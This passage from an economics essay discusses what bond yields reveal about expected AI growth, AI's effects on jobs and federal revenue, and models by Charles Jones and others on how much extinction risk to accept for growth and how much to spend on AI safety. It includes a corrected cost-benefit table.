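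Yields could also be low for other reasons. If most of the gains from AI go to people who own shares in AI companies, everyone else may want the safety of government bonds, which pushes yields down. In Caleb Maresca's model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Wachter and Wachter infer from companies' investment that expected long-run growth is about 7 percent, but their estimate of the safe rate rises by only about half a percentage point because that growth is so uncertain.

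We therefore can't tell from bond yields whether investors expect an AI boom, and the yields give governments little reason to raise their discount rates yet. Uncertainty about AI may matter more. In Wachter and Wachter's model, the extra return investors demand for holding shares rises by about three percentage points. That lowers the value of inventions that pay off mainly in a boom and raises the value of unemployment benefits, which pay out if people lose their jobs to AI.

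### Lost jobs and larger output

It is still hard to tell how many jobs AI has taken. Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues reported in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed work. But Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) found almost no effect on pay or hours in Denmark. Both studies predate the AI agents of 2026. For the scientists surveyed in 2026, at least, saving time has mostly led to more research.

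If many people lose their jobs, the need for income support will rise quickly. Retraining may not help much, since job training had one of the lowest returns in Hendren and Sprung-Keyser's comparison.

Faster growth could pay for this help and for more research. If AI added half a point to growth every year for ten years, output would end up about 5 percent higher. In an economy of today's size, about $31.5 trillion, that is $1.6 trillion a year. Federal taxes would take about $270 billion of it, enough to double both civil research and food aid. But Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by only about 0.7 percent over a decade. A 0.7 percent rise in output would bring in less than $40 billion a year in federal taxes.

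Some evidence suggests that AI is already raising output. AI investment accounted for about a fifth of the 2.2 percent growth in American GDP in the year to the end of 2025, according to Wachter and Wachter. But building data centres is different from making the whole economy more productive, and the federal government still borrowed nearly $2 trillion in fiscal 2026. It also gets about a third of its revenue from payroll taxes, so it could lose money if profits replaced wages. Even a richer government would have to choose to spend the money on poor people, and in 2025 Congress cut taxes and poor people's benefits in the same act.

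### How much risk to accept for growth

Clancy weighed the benefits of science against the danger of engineered viruses. Charles Jones made a similar comparison for AI in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In a simple version of his model, AI raises incomes by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone, and people decide how long to use it. They value a year of life at six times their annual consumption.

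When *e* is 1, they should use the AI for about 40 years. That makes them 55 times richer if they survive, but they have a one in three chance of dying first. When *e* is 2, they should stop after four or five years, with incomes about 57 percent higher and a total risk of about 4 percent. This is because, at the higher value, extra money soon adds little to their lives, while they still lose everything if they die. Someone who uses a high *e* to argue for food aid should therefore also be more cautious about AI.

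Jones found that people should accept much larger risks if AI also helps them live longer. Someone with 40 years left who could have 80 instead would break even at a 50% chance of immediate death, ignoring discounting and any gain in income. However, *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, a commentary on the model, shows that the case for accepting high risks weakens if growth can also come from other sources. It also adds the option of pausing AI to work on safety.

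### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will develop AI and asks what safety is worth. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per person. During the Covid pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

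Jones's main case assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction over ten years. It also assumes that unlimited spending could remove half of that risk and that spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, though it was zero in a third of them. These calculations give no weight to future generations.

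The 15.8 percent is hard to reconcile with the assumptions behind it. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years would cost about 1.6 years of GDP, but cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000 a person, or 0.4 years of GDP. The model appears to compare the cost of one year's spending with the benefit of all ten. The table shows what the first dollar would return with the full cost included.

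| Assumption | Jones's best yearly spending, share of GDP | Return on the first dollar, full cost counted |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% | $0.42 |
| Risk of 2% instead of 1% | 23.2% | $0.85 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | $0.98 |
| Counting one future generation | 29.5% | $1.27 |

With this correction, the main case justifies no spending, but modest changes to it reverse that result. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At 5 percent, the first dollar spent would return about $2.10, even for people who care only about themselves.

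Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending to guard against catastrophes, even without special concern for the distant future. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also conclude that society spends far too little on AI safety, although they find that the acceptable level of risk depends heavily on how risk-averse people are.

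A smaller proposal, a single payment of $30 billion for AI safety research, is easier to judge. At $10 million a life, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so the payment would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by about one in 110,000. That is a small reduction, but nobody has measured how much a dollar of safety research reduces the risk. The money also needn't come from welfare or other science, and Jones raises the possibility of taxing the chips that AI companies use.
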